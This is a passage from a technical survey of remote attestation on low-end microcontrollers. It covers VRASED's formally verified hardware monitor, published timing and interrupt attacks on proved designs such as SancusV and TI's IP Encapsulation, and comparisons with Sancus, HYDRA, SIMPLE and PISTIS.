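- One keeps the reset signal on until PC reaches 0, so that software cannot resume before the processor has cleared its registers.

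HACL∗ leaves key material in the reserved memory after a run, but no other software can read it there. This holds even if power is cut in the middle of a run, so the chip does not need SMART's hardware for erasing all memory at every boot.

### One state machine, step by step

The monitor consists of several small state machines, each a circuit that is always in one of a few states and moves between them according to its inputs. One machine enforces both the interrupt rule and the rules for entry and exit. It has five states: Outside, First, Middle, Last and Reset. The first four record where PC is relative to the attestation code.

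- From **Outside**, the machine stays put while PC is outside the attestation code. It moves to First if PC reaches CRmin and no interrupt occurs.
- From **First**, it moves to Middle when PC moves past the first instruction.
- From **Middle**, it moves to Last when PC reaches CRmax.
- From **Last**, it returns to Outside when PC leaves the attestation code.
- From **Reset**, it returns to Outside when PC is 0.

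Each of the first four states also allows PC to stay unchanged, because an MSP430 instruction takes between one and six cycles. Any other input sends the machine to Reset, including an interrupt at any point from First to Last. A jump into the middle of the code fails because the only path from Outside to Middle goes through First.

Suppose the attestation code occupies addresses 100 to 199, and malware has prepared an interrupt whose handler is at address 180, inside the ROM. A timer triggers the interrupt in the fifth cycle:

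| Cycle | PC | irq | New state | reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | Outside | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | First | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | First | 0 |
| 4 | 102 | 0 | Middle | 0 |
| 5 | 120 | 1 | Reset | 1 |
| 6 | 120 | 0 | Reset | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | Outside | 0 |

The handler at 180 never runs. The reset signal goes to 1 in the same cycle as the interrupt because the machine's output depends on its current input as well as its current state. Resetting immediately matters most for the key-access rule, because a single MSP430 instruction can access memory more than once. If the monitor reacted late, an instruction might read part of the key and copy it elsewhere.

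### What the model checker did

Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a finite model for a violation of a stated rule. The model consists of a set of states S, a set of starting states S₀ ⊆ S, and a relation T ⊆ S × S that specifies which states can follow which. The checker starts from S₀ and follows T. If it finds a violation, it can return the steps that led there. If the machine above had lacked the interrupt check, the checker would have found a sequence like the first five rows of the table, but with reset still at 0 in the fifth.

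De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues first used the model checker NuSMV to check each state machine separately against its own rules. They then wrote the machines in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and combined them into one monitor that resets the chip whenever any of them signals a reset. A tool called Verilog2SMV translated the combined circuit back into NuSMV's input language, and NuSMV checked it against all ten rules at once. The automatic translation matters because a model written by hand might have differed slightly from the circuit that runs on the chip.

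On a 3.4 GHz desktop computer, the final check took 0.28 seconds and used 13.6 MB of memory. It needed so little because the model contains only the monitor. Checking a model of the whole chip would have been infeasible, since 64 KB of memory alone can be in 2^524,288 different states.

Leaving out the processor and its software also makes the result more general. The check allows the monitor's input signals to take any values in any order. If the axioms hold, any program that tries to read the key has to do so through these signals, so the check covers every program, including future malware.

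The check does not establish that the device is usable, because each rule requires a reset under certain conditions and none forbids a reset at other times. A monitor that kept the chip in permanent reset would pass all ten. The evidence that VRASED avoids this comes from running it on a Basys3 board, which carries a reprogrammable chip. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues ran it with a small application that counts on a row of lights. Whenever the count reaches a multiple of ten, the application runs the attestation code and then resumes counting.

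### From the rules to soundness

The ten rules constrain the monitor, but they do not mention HMAC or say what a tag is worth. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues define two goals for the whole system, which they call soundness and security. Soundness means that a run which finishes without a reset produces the correct tag for the memory as it was when the run began:

G: { start ∧ [¬reset U end] → F: [end ∧ MR = tag] }

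Here *start* means PC is at CRmin while the attested memory holds M and MR holds the challenge. *End* means PC is at CRmax, and *tag* is HMAC(KDF(K, Chal), M). The formula requires that if a run reaches its last instruction without a reset, MR holds the right tag at that instruction.

HACL∗'s correctness proof supplies most of what soundness requires, but it is written in F∗, which temporal logic tools cannot process. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues therefore restated it by hand as a temporal formula. The formula resembles the definition of soundness but adds four conditions that must hold throughout the run: no interrupt occurs, and the attestation code, the key and the attested memory do not change. They then proved soundness by showing that VRASED meets these conditions.

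1. The attestation code and the key cannot change, because they are in ROM.
2. The interrupt rule means that an interrupt during the run would cause a reset, and the definition covers only runs without one.
3. The attested memory cannot change, for reasons that take three rules. Only the processor or DMA can write to memory. The exit rule keeps the processor inside the attestation code until the last instruction. Another rule lets that code write only to XS and MR, which do not overlap with the attested memory. The DMA rule keeps DMA off.

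The third step rules out the moving attack, in which malware moves into memory that the attestation code has already read. It also shows why the verifier must choose a region that excludes peripheral registers that change without any write from the processor or DMA, such as a timer's counter.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues also checked this reasoning with an automated tool called Spot. They wrote the rules, the HMAC formula and a short model of the chip's memory in temporal logic, and Spot confirmed that together these imply soundness. They published the proofs with the source code.

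The definition is weaker than it looks in two respects. First, it covers only runs that reach the last instruction, so attestation code that looped forever would satisfy it. HACL∗ provides the assurance that runs finish. Second, F only requires the right tag to appear at the end of some run, now or later. If the first run returned a wrong tag and a later run with the same challenge and memory returned the right one, the formula would still be true. The hand-written HMAC formula has this second weakness too. Neither point suggests a fault in VRASED, because the F∗ proof applies to every call.

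### From soundness to security

Security means that malware cannot produce a valid tag for contents that the memory did not hold. This is again defined by a game, with the same threshold for security as in the 2014 game. Malware can change the attested memory and call the attestation code any number of times, before and after it receives a random challenge. It then outputs contents M and a tag σ. It wins if σ = HMAC(KDF(K, Chal), M) and M differs from the contents of the attested memory at the measurement time *t*.

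The theorem does not close the time-of-check gap. Malware that erases itself just before the measurement and returns just afterwards does not win this game, because the memory was clean at time *t*.

The game assumes that malware cannot change the memory during a run and does not know the key. Soundness justifies the first assumption. The 2014 game treated the device's state as a single fixed value but had no comparable property to justify doing so.

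The second assumption needs its own argument. Malware might learn the key in four ways:

- It might read the key region directly. The key-access rule and a DMA rule prevent this.
- It might read working memory that the attestation code has written. The rules on XS prevent this, and the only other place where the code can write is MR, which holds the finished tag when the run ends.
- It might read registers after the run. Axiom A6 excludes this.
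- It might time the run. HACL∗'s secret independence excludes this, because the code's path does not depend on the key.

Spot checked the first two points, and the other two rest on written arguments.

The last step is a reduction, a standard form of proof in cryptography. If malware could win the game, someone could use it to build a program that forges HMAC tags. Cryptographers believe that forging HMAC tags is infeasible, so no such malware should exist. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues did this step by hand, and it is the least complete part of the proof. The forging program must simulate a working device for the malware, but they do not describe how it would answer the malware's calls to the attestation code.

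The reduction also needs a stronger assumption than the theorem states. The one-time key is an output of HMAC, and De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues treat it as indistinguishable from a random key on the grounds that HMAC is a secure MAC. But a secure MAC's tags only have to be hard to forge, and they need not look random. For example, adding a zero byte to the end of every tag leaves the tags just as hard to forge but makes them easy to tell from random strings. The argument requires HMAC to be a pseudorandom function, meaning that nobody without the key can distinguish its outputs from random ones. This is a standard belief about HMAC with SHA-256, so the conclusion very likely stands.

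### Which links a machine checked

| Link in the argument | Basis |
|---|---|
| The monitor obeys the ten rules | Machine-checked with NuSMV |
| The HMAC code matches the published standard | Machine-checked with F∗ and Z3 |
| Translation from F∗ to C preserves this | Proof on paper, plus trust in KreMLin |
| The temporal formula for HMAC says the same as the F∗ proof | Translation by hand |
| The rules and the HMAC formula imply soundness | Machine-checked with Spot |
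| Other software cannot read the key or the code's working memory | Machine-checked with Spot |
| Malware therefore learns nothing about the key | Argument on paper |
| Winning the game would mean forging HMAC | Argument on paper |
| HMAC is hard to forge | Assumption |
| The processor follows A1 to A5 | Assumption |
| The compiler follows A6 and A7 | Assumption |
| Nobody attacks the chip physically | Assumption |

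The proof also assumes that the checking tools are correct, since a bug in one of them could let a false result through. Zinzindohoué and colleagues warn that guarantees like theirs depend on a large body of trusted software.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues write that they verified all trusted components and their combination. This claim is fair for the monitor and the HMAC function's C code, but too strong for the whole device, because the processor and the compiler are trusted components too. The assumptions about them are natural places to look for an attack. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens later studied the insecurity of embedded designs with security proofs.

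Existing methods could strengthen some of the weaker links in VRASED's proof. In *Verified correctness and security of OpenSSL HMAC*, Beringer, Petcher and colleagues (2015) used one proof assistant, Coq, to prove that the C code for HMAC with SHA-256 matches the standard, that the compiled program behaves like the C code, and that HMAC is a pseudorandom function if SHA-256 has certain properties. Coq also checked how the three proofs fit together, so nobody had to translate a result by hand from one logic to another. VRASED's reduction needs the third result for its one-time key.

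VRASED could not have adopted that work unchanged. Beringer and colleagues carried out their proof for Intel processors, and it depends on CompCert, a verified compiler that had no version for the MSP430 at the time. Their proof also leaves out timing leaks, which HACL∗ covers. Given their result, the hand translation and the paper reduction seem to have been ways to save effort, whereas the missing compiler was a real obstacle.

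### What it costs

The table compares the standard version of VRASED with two alternatives that do without reserved memory. All three measure 4 KB at 8 MHz.

| Version | Added logic cells | ROM (bytes) | Reserved RAM (bytes) | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with reserved memory | 193 (6.3%) | 4,500 | 2,332 | 450 |
| Erasing memory in the attestation code | 176 (5.8%) | 4,522 | 0 | 452 |
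| Running HMAC a second time | 176 (5.8%) | 4,570 | 0 | 900 |

The third version runs HACL∗ a second time with a dummy key of zeros. HACL∗ always places its variables at the same positions on the stack for inputs of the same length, so the second run overwrites everything the first left behind, with no new code to verify. This doubles the running time, however, and both alternatives need extra hardware to erase memory at every boot, in case a reset interrupts a run.

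The percentages count only logic, so they are not comparable with SMART's 10% increase in chip area, most of which was ROM. The HMAC code takes up 96% of VRASED's ROM too.

Sources disagree about some of the hardware figures, though all of them are small. The text of the 2018 preprint gives 19 added registers and 434 added lines of Verilog, but its table implies 37 registers (5.4%) and 587 lines (about 15%). The table is right, since the text of the 2019 version agrees with it. In a 2024 overview, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues put the increase at 4.5% for registers and about 2% for look-up tables, the small blocks that hold a reprogrammable chip's logic. The 2019 figure for look-up tables was 6.6%, and the overview does not explain the difference.

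The reserved memory is a heavier burden than the logic. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe it as 3.5% of the chip's 64 KB address space, but most of that space is not RAM. The 2,332 reserved bytes would take up 57% of the RAM on an MSP430 with 4 KB and 14% on one with 16 KB. The smallest chips would probably have to use one of the alternatives.

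## Attacks on designs that had been proved secure

VRASED's proof holds only if the chip, the compiler and the attacker match what the proof assumes about them. In 2022, Bognar and colleagues tested how well two designs with security proofs, VRASED and SancusV, met such assumptions. SancusV is a version of Sancus, an academic design that extends the same OpenMSP430 processor to isolate small protected programs, called enclaves, from all other software. SancusV lets other code interrupt an enclave, and its designers proved on paper that this gives an attacker no new way to learn the enclave's secrets.

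Bognar and colleagues wrote their attacks as programs and ran them on each design's published hardware code in a cycle-accurate simulator, which reproduces what the circuit does in every clock cycle. They also published the expected output, so anyone can repeat the attacks without a chip. Every attack violated a property that the designers had proved. In *Beyond the Surface*, a set of slides about this work, Van Bulck (2024) counts more than 16 mismatches and omissions across the two systems. These are gaps between model and system, some as small as one clock cycle, rather than separate ways to steal a key.

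The 2022 study attributes the gaps to implementations that differ from the model, models that omit something a real attacker can do, and mistakes in the reasoning.

### Hardware and code that differ from the model

Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, list seven places where the 2022 study found that the SancusV hardware departed from its model:

| The model's assumption | The hardware's behaviour |
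|---|---|
| The first instruction after an interrupt takes its normal time | It takes one extra cycle |
| No instruction takes more than 6 cycles | One takes 7 |
| Software cannot resume the same interrupted enclave repeatedly | It can |
| An interrupt handler cannot restart the enclave it interrupted | It can |
| Only one enclave exists | Software can create several |
| An enclave cannot access unprotected memory | It can |
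| An enclave cannot change how interrupts behave | It can |

An interrupt that arrives during an instruction has to wait for it to finish. The length of the wait can reveal which instruction was running, and so which branch of the program a secret selected. SancusV hides this by padding every wait to the same length, assuming that no instruction takes more than six cycles. A seven-cycle instruction defeats SancusV's security proof because it overruns the padding, and malware can measure the difference with the chip's own timer.

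An optional version of VRASED checks whether a request came from the verifier. *Wait a Cycle*, by Van Dijck, Bognar and Van Bulck, describes a timing leak that the 2022 study found in this check. The code compared the request's tag with the correct one using memcmp, a standard C function that stops at the first difference. The running time therefore showed how much of a guessed tag was right, which made the whole tag far easier to guess.

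This leak probably belongs with the implementation mismatches, because VRASED's designers did consider timing. Their argument relies on HACL∗'s HMAC code being secret-independent, but the comparison is not part of that code. The standard version of VRASED does not make this comparison, so it does not have the leak.

### Attackers with abilities the model lacks

VRASED's written argument covers an attacker who times a whole attestation run, but not one who times individual instructions. *Intellectual Property Exposure* (Bognar, Magnus and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had extended attacks based on interrupt latency from Sancus and Intel's SGX to VRASED.

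The 2022 study also introduced an attack that uses DMA without reading any protected data. The processor and a DMA peripheral share the paths to memory, so a peripheral's request takes longer when the processor is using the same path. An attacker can use these delays to tell when a protected program accesses memory. A model that records only which addresses DMA can read or write cannot represent this leak.

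VRASED resets the chip if an interrupt or DMA activity occurs while the attestation code is running, which should limit what an attacker can learn about the code by either method. But none of the ten rules limits what an attacker can learn from timing.

The compiler is another possible source of timing leaks. Van Dijck and colleagues found that a current MSP430 compiler can turn an equality test between two 32-bit or 64-bit numbers into several shorter tests that stop at the first difference. This adds a branch that is not in the C code. VRASED's two compiler axioms require clean registers and correct results, but neither requires the compiler to preserve secret independence. HMAC has little reason to compare secret values, so this leak probably does not arise in VRASED's HMAC code. Still, the proof needs a third compiler axiom to exclude leaks of this kind.

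### Mistakes in the reasoning

The 2022 study's deductive errors presumably concern VRASED, because Busi, Degano and colleagues write in *Exceptions Prove the Rule* that nobody before them had found a mistake in the logic of the SancusV proof. That proof is meant to show that if an attacker who cannot interrupt enclaves is unable to tell two of them apart, an attacker who can interrupt them is also unable to. Busi, Degano and colleagues found a counterexample in the model's treatment of exceptions, which occur when an enclave attempts an illegal memory access.

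In their example, a secret selects one of two branches. The first has two one-cycle instructions followed by an illegal four-cycle write, and the second has a single illegal six-cycle write. Both cause an exception after six cycles, so an attacker who can't use interrupts can't tell them apart. An attacker who can trigger an interrupt early in the sequence can. In the first branch, the interrupt takes effect after a short instruction, before any exception. In the second, the interrupt has to wait for the long instruction, and the exception from that instruction cancels the interrupt.

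The proposed repair changes the timing of exceptions in the model, so that the two branches differ even without interrupts. The secret still leaks, but the theorem is true again because attackers with and without interrupts can now both see the leak. The theorem guarantees only that interrupts do not let an attacker learn more, not that enclaves keep their secrets.

According to Van Bulck, the SancusV model takes up about 35 pages and the proof was done with pen and paper. Busi, Degano and colleagues conclude that such proofs need support from software tools. VRASED has that support for most of its argument, but not for the final reduction to HMAC.

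### Patches and derived designs

Bognar and colleagues published simple patches for many of the flaws but describe them as ad hoc. Each patch corrects one mistake in one reference implementation. The patches do not keep the hardware and the model in agreement later, reveal further attacker abilities, or check the rest of the reasoning, so they cannot show that no other flaws remain.

VRASED's developers replaced memcmp in its request check with their own function, which goes through every byte even after finding a difference. But this function does less work on the bytes after the first difference, so its running time still depends on the secret. In simulation, Van Dijck and colleagues measured 60 clock cycles for a guess with no correct bytes and 138 for one with five.

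Later designs, including RATA, reused this function. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) introduced RATA to detect changes between measurements. Van Dijck and colleagues also found the function in ACFA and TRAIN. They expect the effect to depend on the application, since a forged request may waste a device's time in one system and do more damage in another.

Designs built on VRASED can inherit flaws in its security argument as well as in its code. RATA builds on VRASED because VRASED's formal definitions make it possible to reason about the combined system. *CASU* (2022), a scheme for secure software updates, uses VRASED to check each update and claims to inherit its security properties. If one of VRASED's assumptions fails, a proof that relies on its theorem also loses support, even if the new design shares none of the faulty code.

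Bognar and colleagues warn in their 2022 study that their attacks may also affect RATA, PURE and APEX. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) introduced APEX, which proves that a device has run a particular program. Bognar and colleagues demonstrated one attack on APEX, against an extension of VRASED that protects peripherals. They tested the others only on VRASED, so whether a derivative is vulnerable depends on which parts of VRASED it reuses.

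### A commercial chip without the same guards

Since 2014, Texas Instruments has sold MSP430 chips with a feature called Intellectual Property Encapsulation, which was released without a published security proof. It reserves a region of memory for code and data that only instructions inside the region should be able to read or change, and the company recommends it for storing secret keys. The hardware compares the program counter with the region's boundaries, much as SMART and VRASED do to control access to the key.

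Bognar and colleagues tested the memory access guard on four commercial boards in a 2024 study. The hardware does not enforce a single entry point, so outside code can jump to any instruction in the protected region. It also allows interrupts while protected code is running, without hiding the contents of the registers. They showed that these weaknesses can expose everything in the region. The two missing properties, controlled invocation and uninterruptibility, are among the five that Francillon and colleagues derived in 2014. This is good practical evidence that guarding memory access alone is not enough.

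One Texas Instruments document recommends turning off interrupts while protected code runs. This does not solve the problem, because malware can jump past the instruction that turns them off, and some interrupts stay on even when that instruction runs.

The study also found that outside code could overwrite protected memory in one case. The researchers suspect that the processor moves the program counter to the next instruction before the current one has finished. The access check would then use the wrong address for a write and treat an instruction outside the region as if it were inside.

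VRASED's processor, OpenMSP430, behaves in a very similar way. During a function call, its program counter changes twice before the instruction ends. VRASED's axiom A1, that PC always holds the address of the executing instruction, is therefore false for the processor's own counter. The axiom is true for VRASED because the designers added a buffer that keeps the old address until the instruction's last cycle. Sancus has the same buffer, and when the researchers removed it, the flaw appeared there too. NuSMV could not have caught a missing buffer in VRASED, because the designers used it to check only the monitor and assumed that the PC signal satisfied A1.

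Texas Instruments reproduced the attacks and issued a security advisory for the overwriting flaw, with a severity score of 7.1 out of 10. It considers the other weaknesses out of scope because it says the feature is meant to prevent direct reading of the memory, not indirect inference.

### Checking the real design automatically

Deriving the model from the hardware can help narrow the gap. Busi, Focardi and Luccio built ALVIE, a tool that does this for Sancus. The user specifies an enclave and what an attacker can do. ALVIE then runs many combinations of enclave and attacker actions on a simulator generated from the hardware code, and uses the results to learn a finite-state machine that predicts what the attacker will observe.

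ALVIE does this for two secret values and for two attackers: W, who cannot interrupt the enclave, and I, who can. If T(s) is the enclave with secret s, and ≡ means that the attacker observes no difference, the tool checks whether

W[T(0)] ≡ W[T(1)] ⇒ I[T(0)] ≡ I[T(1)]

This is a testable version of the SancusV theorem. The condition on the left excludes enclaves that leak their secret even without interrupts, since preventing those leaks is the programmer's responsibility.

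Busi and colleagues rediscovered six of the seven mismatches in the table above. The seventh involves creating several enclaves, which ALVIE could not yet simulate. For each of the six, they confirmed that the patch worked and that no later version undid it. They also found two new mismatches in the latest, fully patched version. In the hardware, an illegal memory access or an explicit reset instruction in an enclave restarts the processor, but the model handles both differently. An attacker who can use interrupts can learn a secret from whether the restart comes before the interrupt.

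VRASED also resets the chip after a violation, but these resets should not reveal the key. VRASED's attestation code is fixed and does not break the monitor's rules, so resets depend on what malware does, not on the key.

ALVIE's assurance is statistical. ALVIE tests a learned model by comparing its predictions with the simulator's behavior on random sequences of actions, starting with 530 sequences at the settings used. If ALVIE finds no leak, then with at least 96% confidence, the probability that the check made no error is at least 96%. This guarantee applies to randomly sampled sequences, but an attacker can search for a rare one that leaks. ALVIE also covers only the attacker abilities that the user specifies, so it cannot find abilities missing from the threat model.

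In *Principled Symbolic Validation of Enclaves on Low-End Microcontrollers*, Goossens and Van Bulck later automated the analysis of Sancus enclave software by adapting a tool called Pandora. Pandora uses symbolic execution, which runs a program with unknown values in place of its inputs and so covers many inputs at once. It found more than six vulnerabilities that researchers had already found by hand, but no new ones. It does not simulate interrupts, and extending it to other MSP430 designs is future work.

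### What VRASED's theorem still establishes

Formal proof is still worth the effort despite these findings, because it forces designers to state what they rely on. This exposes some flaws, such as SMART's endless loop, before anyone builds the device. VRASED's definition of soundness also shows that TrustLite, an earlier design for somewhat larger chips, does not stop malware that moves during a measurement. The Texas Instruments chips, which had no such proof, lacked protections that VRASED and Sancus had from the start or added early. Van Bulck concludes that formal models are valuable when testing guides and refines them.

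VRASED's theorem guarantees that malware has a negligible chance of passing off false memory contents as real only if its assumptions about the chip, the compiler, the attacker and HMAC hold and the hand-written steps of the proof are correct. The model checker's result is more certain, and testing more malware against the ten rules would not strengthen it.

An attack on VRASED has to exploit a false assumption, a mistake in the hand-written steps of the proof, or code outside the verified design. Anyone who wants to use VRASED on a new chip should test the assumptions on the actual hardware code and compiled program, starting with the buffered program counter.

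## Other places to put the guard: hardware, microkernel or software alone

VRASED protects its key with a small custom circuit. Several other designs keep the shared key and the MAC but use a different guard, ranging from a much larger circuit to no new hardware.

### Sancus: everything in hardware

*Sancus* (Noorman, Agten and colleagues, 2013) describes a processor that holds the keys, computes the checksum and isolates protected programs, so the device owner doesn't have to trust any software. The design is for devices that run software from several companies, each of which can check remotely that its own program is running unaltered. The processor derives a separate key for each program from a master key and the program's code, so altered code gets a different key and cannot produce the right tag.

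Sancus computes the checksum in hardware. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues report that this takes 1.3 million cycles for 4 KB, about a third of VRASED's time. But Sancus adds 12 times as many look-up tables as VRASED and 22 times as many registers. This increases the OpenMSP430 processor's look-up tables by roughly 80% and more than doubles its registers.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues also object that Sancus's 128-bit hash is too short to resist collisions (two inputs with the same hash). This matters less for a keyed tag, because an attacker without the key cannot search for collisions on their own computer.

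Repairs are a bigger problem. *PISTIS* (Grisafi, Ammar and colleagues, 2022) points out that fixing a flaw in a pure hardware design means replacing every affected device. The interrupt attacks on Sancus show that such flaws occur. Sancus also has no protection against DMA.

### TrustLite and TyTAN: a programmable memory guard

An ordinary memory protection unit checks each memory access against a table of permitted address ranges. TrustLite (2014) and TyTAN (2015) use an "execution-aware" unit, which also checks which code made the request, as the *AsiaCCS Attestation Tutorial* explains. A rule can then allow only the attestation code to read the key. SMART's guard does the same for one fixed program. In TrustLite and TyTAN, software fills in the table, so one chip can protect several programs, but that software must be trustworthy. TyTAN extends TrustLite to devices with real-time deadlines.

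Both designs allow interrupts. TrustLite changes the processor's exception engine, the circuit that handles interrupts, so that an interrupt does not expose the attestation code's registers. *HYDRA* (Eldefrawy, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) says this engine makes attestation uninterruptible, but de Oliveira Nunes and colleagues consider TrustLite vulnerable to self-relocating malware.

The disagreement arises because running attestation without interruption serves two purposes. One is to keep an interrupt from leaking the key. The HYDRA paper covers only this purpose, and TrustLite achieves it. The other is to keep malware from using an interrupt to carry out the moving attack, in which it hides in memory that the attestation code has already read.

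Locking the measured region would stop this, but programs that needed to write there would have to wait until the measurement finished, which would defeat much of the purpose of allowing interrupts.

### HYDRA: a verified kernel on a larger processor

HYDRA runs on processors with privilege levels and virtual memory, which let an operating-system kernel keep one program out of another's memory without any change to the chip. This protection holds only if the kernel has no exploitable bugs. Eldefrawy and colleagues cite a flaw in Qualcomm's kernel for Arm's TrustZone that let attackers run their own code in the kernel. Someone used the flaw to recover the master keys of Android's disk encryption.

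HYDRA therefore uses seL4, a microkernel that handles only basic functions such as scheduling, memory and messages between processes, and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. A machine-checked proof shows that seL4 behaves as its specification requires. Unlike VRASED's proof, it extends to the compiled binary, so it does not depend on a trusted compiler.

seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token, kept by the kernel, that lets a process use a particular object in a particular way, such as reading one region of memory. HYDRA sets these up when the device starts:

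1. Boot code in ROM checks a digital signature on seL4 and loads it only if the signature is valid.
2. seL4 checks a hash of the attestation process and starts that process first. It gives the process the highest priority and capabilities for all memory outside the kernel.
3. The attestation process starts every other process with a lower priority, a separate address space and no capability for the attestation process's own memory.

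This arrangement covers the five properties that Francillon and colleagues derived. Other processes cannot read the key, the attestation code or its working memory, and they cannot change the code after the boot checks. They have no access to the kernel object that holds the attestation process's program counter and registers, so they cannot make the process start in the wrong place. The attestation process's priority prevents them from interrupting it.

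HYDRA can keep the key in ordinary flash memory, which makes the key easy to replace. But anyone who managed to boot a different kernel could read the key, so its secrecy depends on the signature check in step 1. The case for a shared key is also weaker here, because a 1 GHz processor that verifies a public-key signature at every boot could probably sign its attestation answers too.

#### Measured times

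Eldefrawy and colleagues built HYDRA on a Sabre Lite, a commercial development board with a 1 GHz Arm processor. Each request specifies a process and an address range, and includes a timestamp and a MAC. The attestation process checks that the request is recent and genuine, maps the target memory into its own address space and computes the tag.

| Step | 10 KB (ms) | 1 MB (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the request | 0.004 | 0.004 |
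| Mapping the memory | 0.05 | 8.7 |
| Computing the MAC | 0.48 | 49.0 |
| Total | 0.53 | 57.8 |

The paper's headline result is attesting 10 MB of memory in under 500 ms, using a MAC built on a fast cipher called Speck. That time seems to cover only the MAC computation. At the rates in the table, mapping the memory would bring the total to about 580 ms, and attesting a gigabyte would take about a minute.

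The choice of MAC also affects speed. On the Sabre Lite, Speck and the hash function BLAKE2S were at least 33% faster than the three alternatives, which included HMAC with SHA-256. On a second board, the 2.1 GHz ODROID-XU4, computing a BLAKE2S-based MAC over 10 MB took less than 200 ms. The team tested only the MAC computation on that board because it had no network driver for seL4 and no programmable ROM.

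In the secure configuration, all other processes have to wait during a measurement. In one experiment, Eldefrawy and colleagues instead gave every process the same priority and added up to 20 processes. The time to compute the MAC rose roughly in proportion to their number. This setup is not secure, because processes of equal priority can run in the middle of a measurement and move malware around. Priority controls only which process runs on a given core, so on a chip with several active cores, malware on another core could change the memory during the measurement unless something else prevented it.

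#### What the seL4 proof leaves out

The proof shows that seL4 enforces capabilities correctly, but not that the attestation process hands them out correctly. Eldefrawy and colleagues argue informally that it does. Their full system has 105,360 lines of C, including 9,142 in the kernel. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues later suggested verifying HYDRA as future work.

The seL4 proof also assumes that the hardware, boot code and cache management work correctly, that timing leaks no information, and that DMA is either off or trusted. The DMA assumption is a problem for networked devices because their Ethernet controllers normally use DMA. HYDRA therefore needs an IOMMU, a circuit that limits which memory a peripheral can reach.

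Eldefrawy and colleagues say that, with an IOMMU in place, bugs in the unverified network code could at worst make the device unavailable. This seems too optimistic if the network code runs inside the attestation process, which sets up the network interface and waits for requests. seL4 separates processes from each other but not the parts of a single process, so a memory bug in network code running there could expose the key.

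### SIMPLE and PISTIS: no new hardware

Francillon and colleagues assumed an attacker who can run any instruction, and concluded that a low-end processor needs hardware support to protect the key. SIMPLE and PISTIS avoid that need by controlling which instructions reach the processor.

*SIMPLE* (Ammar, Crispo and Tsudik, 2020) uses a small program called the Security MicroVisor, which a trusted party installs with a programming tool before the device goes into use. The MicroVisor then checks the instructions in every new application and rejects the application if any of them could access the MicroVisor's memory. Some instructions compute their target address only when they run, so a modified compiler replaces them with calls to MicroVisor functions that check the address first. If an attacker uses a different compiler, the MicroVisor still rejects any application that contains unsafe instructions.

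SIMPLE runs on 8-bit AVR chips, which cannot execute code from data memory. It turns interrupts off during attestation and works only on devices without DMA. Unusually, the verifier sends the expected memory tag to the device. The device compares that tag with its own and returns an authenticated yes or no.

The core of the MicroVisor takes up 1,070 bytes of flash memory, and the HMAC code about 6 KB. Measuring all 32 KB of flash on an Arduino Uno at 16 MHz took 2.64 seconds. A second board, with 128 KB at 10 MHz, needed 17.41 seconds.

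PISTIS brings the approach to the MSP430, which is harder to protect. Its processor can execute data, and its instructions vary in length, so malware can hide one instruction inside another and jump into the middle. Before allowing a jump to a computed address, PISTIS checks that two do-nothing instructions come just before the target. It also checks the addresses an application gives the DMA controller.

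Grisafi and colleagues measured 7.4 seconds for PISTIS to attest 64 KB at 8 MHz, about the same rate as VRASED, which also uses HMAC code from HACL∗. The main drawback of PISTIS is that it makes the device's other software larger and slower. Across 13 test applications, programs grew by 41% on average and ran 53% slower, with a worst case of 127%. The slowdown can be much smaller in practice. In a test with a motion sensor and a radio, only 6% of the running time went to code that PISTIS would slow down. PISTIS also occupies 19.5 KB of flash, more than many small chips could spare.

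PISTIS allows interrupts during attestation, which makes the moving attack partly possible again. An interrupt handler could change working memory that the attestation code has not yet read. Moving executable code would be harder, because applications cannot write to program memory directly.

Ammar and colleagues verified that SIMPLE's code is memory-safe and does not crash. Grisafi and colleagues proved that PISTIS's rules for memory isolation work, but did not verify the code that applies them. The MSP430 version of PISTIS is not purely software, because it keeps the keys in a flash section that the chip already protects and relies on the chip's flash controller to block unauthorised writes.

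Ammar and colleagues concede that SIMPLE is weaker than hybrid designs against physical attack. Someone with a programming tool can erase the MicroVisor, but not a guard built into the chip.

### Shared keys in a standard and in smart meters

A specification for commercial chips also allows shared-key attestation. RFC 9783 (2025) defines the attestation token for Arm's Platform Security Architecture, a security framework for connected devices. The device can protect the token with either a public-key signature or a MAC computed using a shared key. The token contains the verifier's challenge and claims about the device, including hashes of its firmware. It uses the Entity Attestation Token format, which *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes as a standard way to encode claims about a device or program.

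A MAC-protected token differs from a VRASED measurement because its firmware hashes date from startup, as in the basic TPM scheme. A fresh challenge therefore proves only that the token is new.

A 2026 design for smart meters has a more serious limitation. Shakiba, Ghaeini and Dorri Nogoorani (2026), in *Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees*, keep the shared key in a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from ordinary software. Inside it, the meter builds a Merkle tree. It hashes each data item, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. For a random challenge N, the meter's answer is

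H = HMAC(K, root ‖ N)

The server computes the same value from its stored copy of the root. The data items include the meter's identifier, configuration and software version, but not a measurement of the running code, so malware that left these records alone would pass the check. The design authenticates stored data, but Shakiba and colleagues go too far when they say it also protects against malware.

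For a tree with 512 data items, they report 2,760 bytes of static memory and 22,564 bytes of dynamic memory. The tree takes up 16,384 bytes of the dynamic memory, just enough for 512 SHA-256 hashes, so the program presumably overwrites the lower levels as it works upwards. Static and dynamic memory together take up about a tenth of the 256 KB on the STM32L5, the microcontroller they propose.

But these measurements come from a virtual machine on a laptop. The virtual machine ran OP-TEE, a secure operating system for larger Arm processors, and the memory figures seem to leave out OP-TEE itself. Attestation took 3.9 seconds with 128 items and 27 seconds with 1,024, mostly because of access to secure storage. These times give little indication of how fast a real meter would be.

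### The designs compared

The times below come from different processors and MAC functions, so they do not rank the designs by speed.

| Design | What protects the key | What the owner must trust | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
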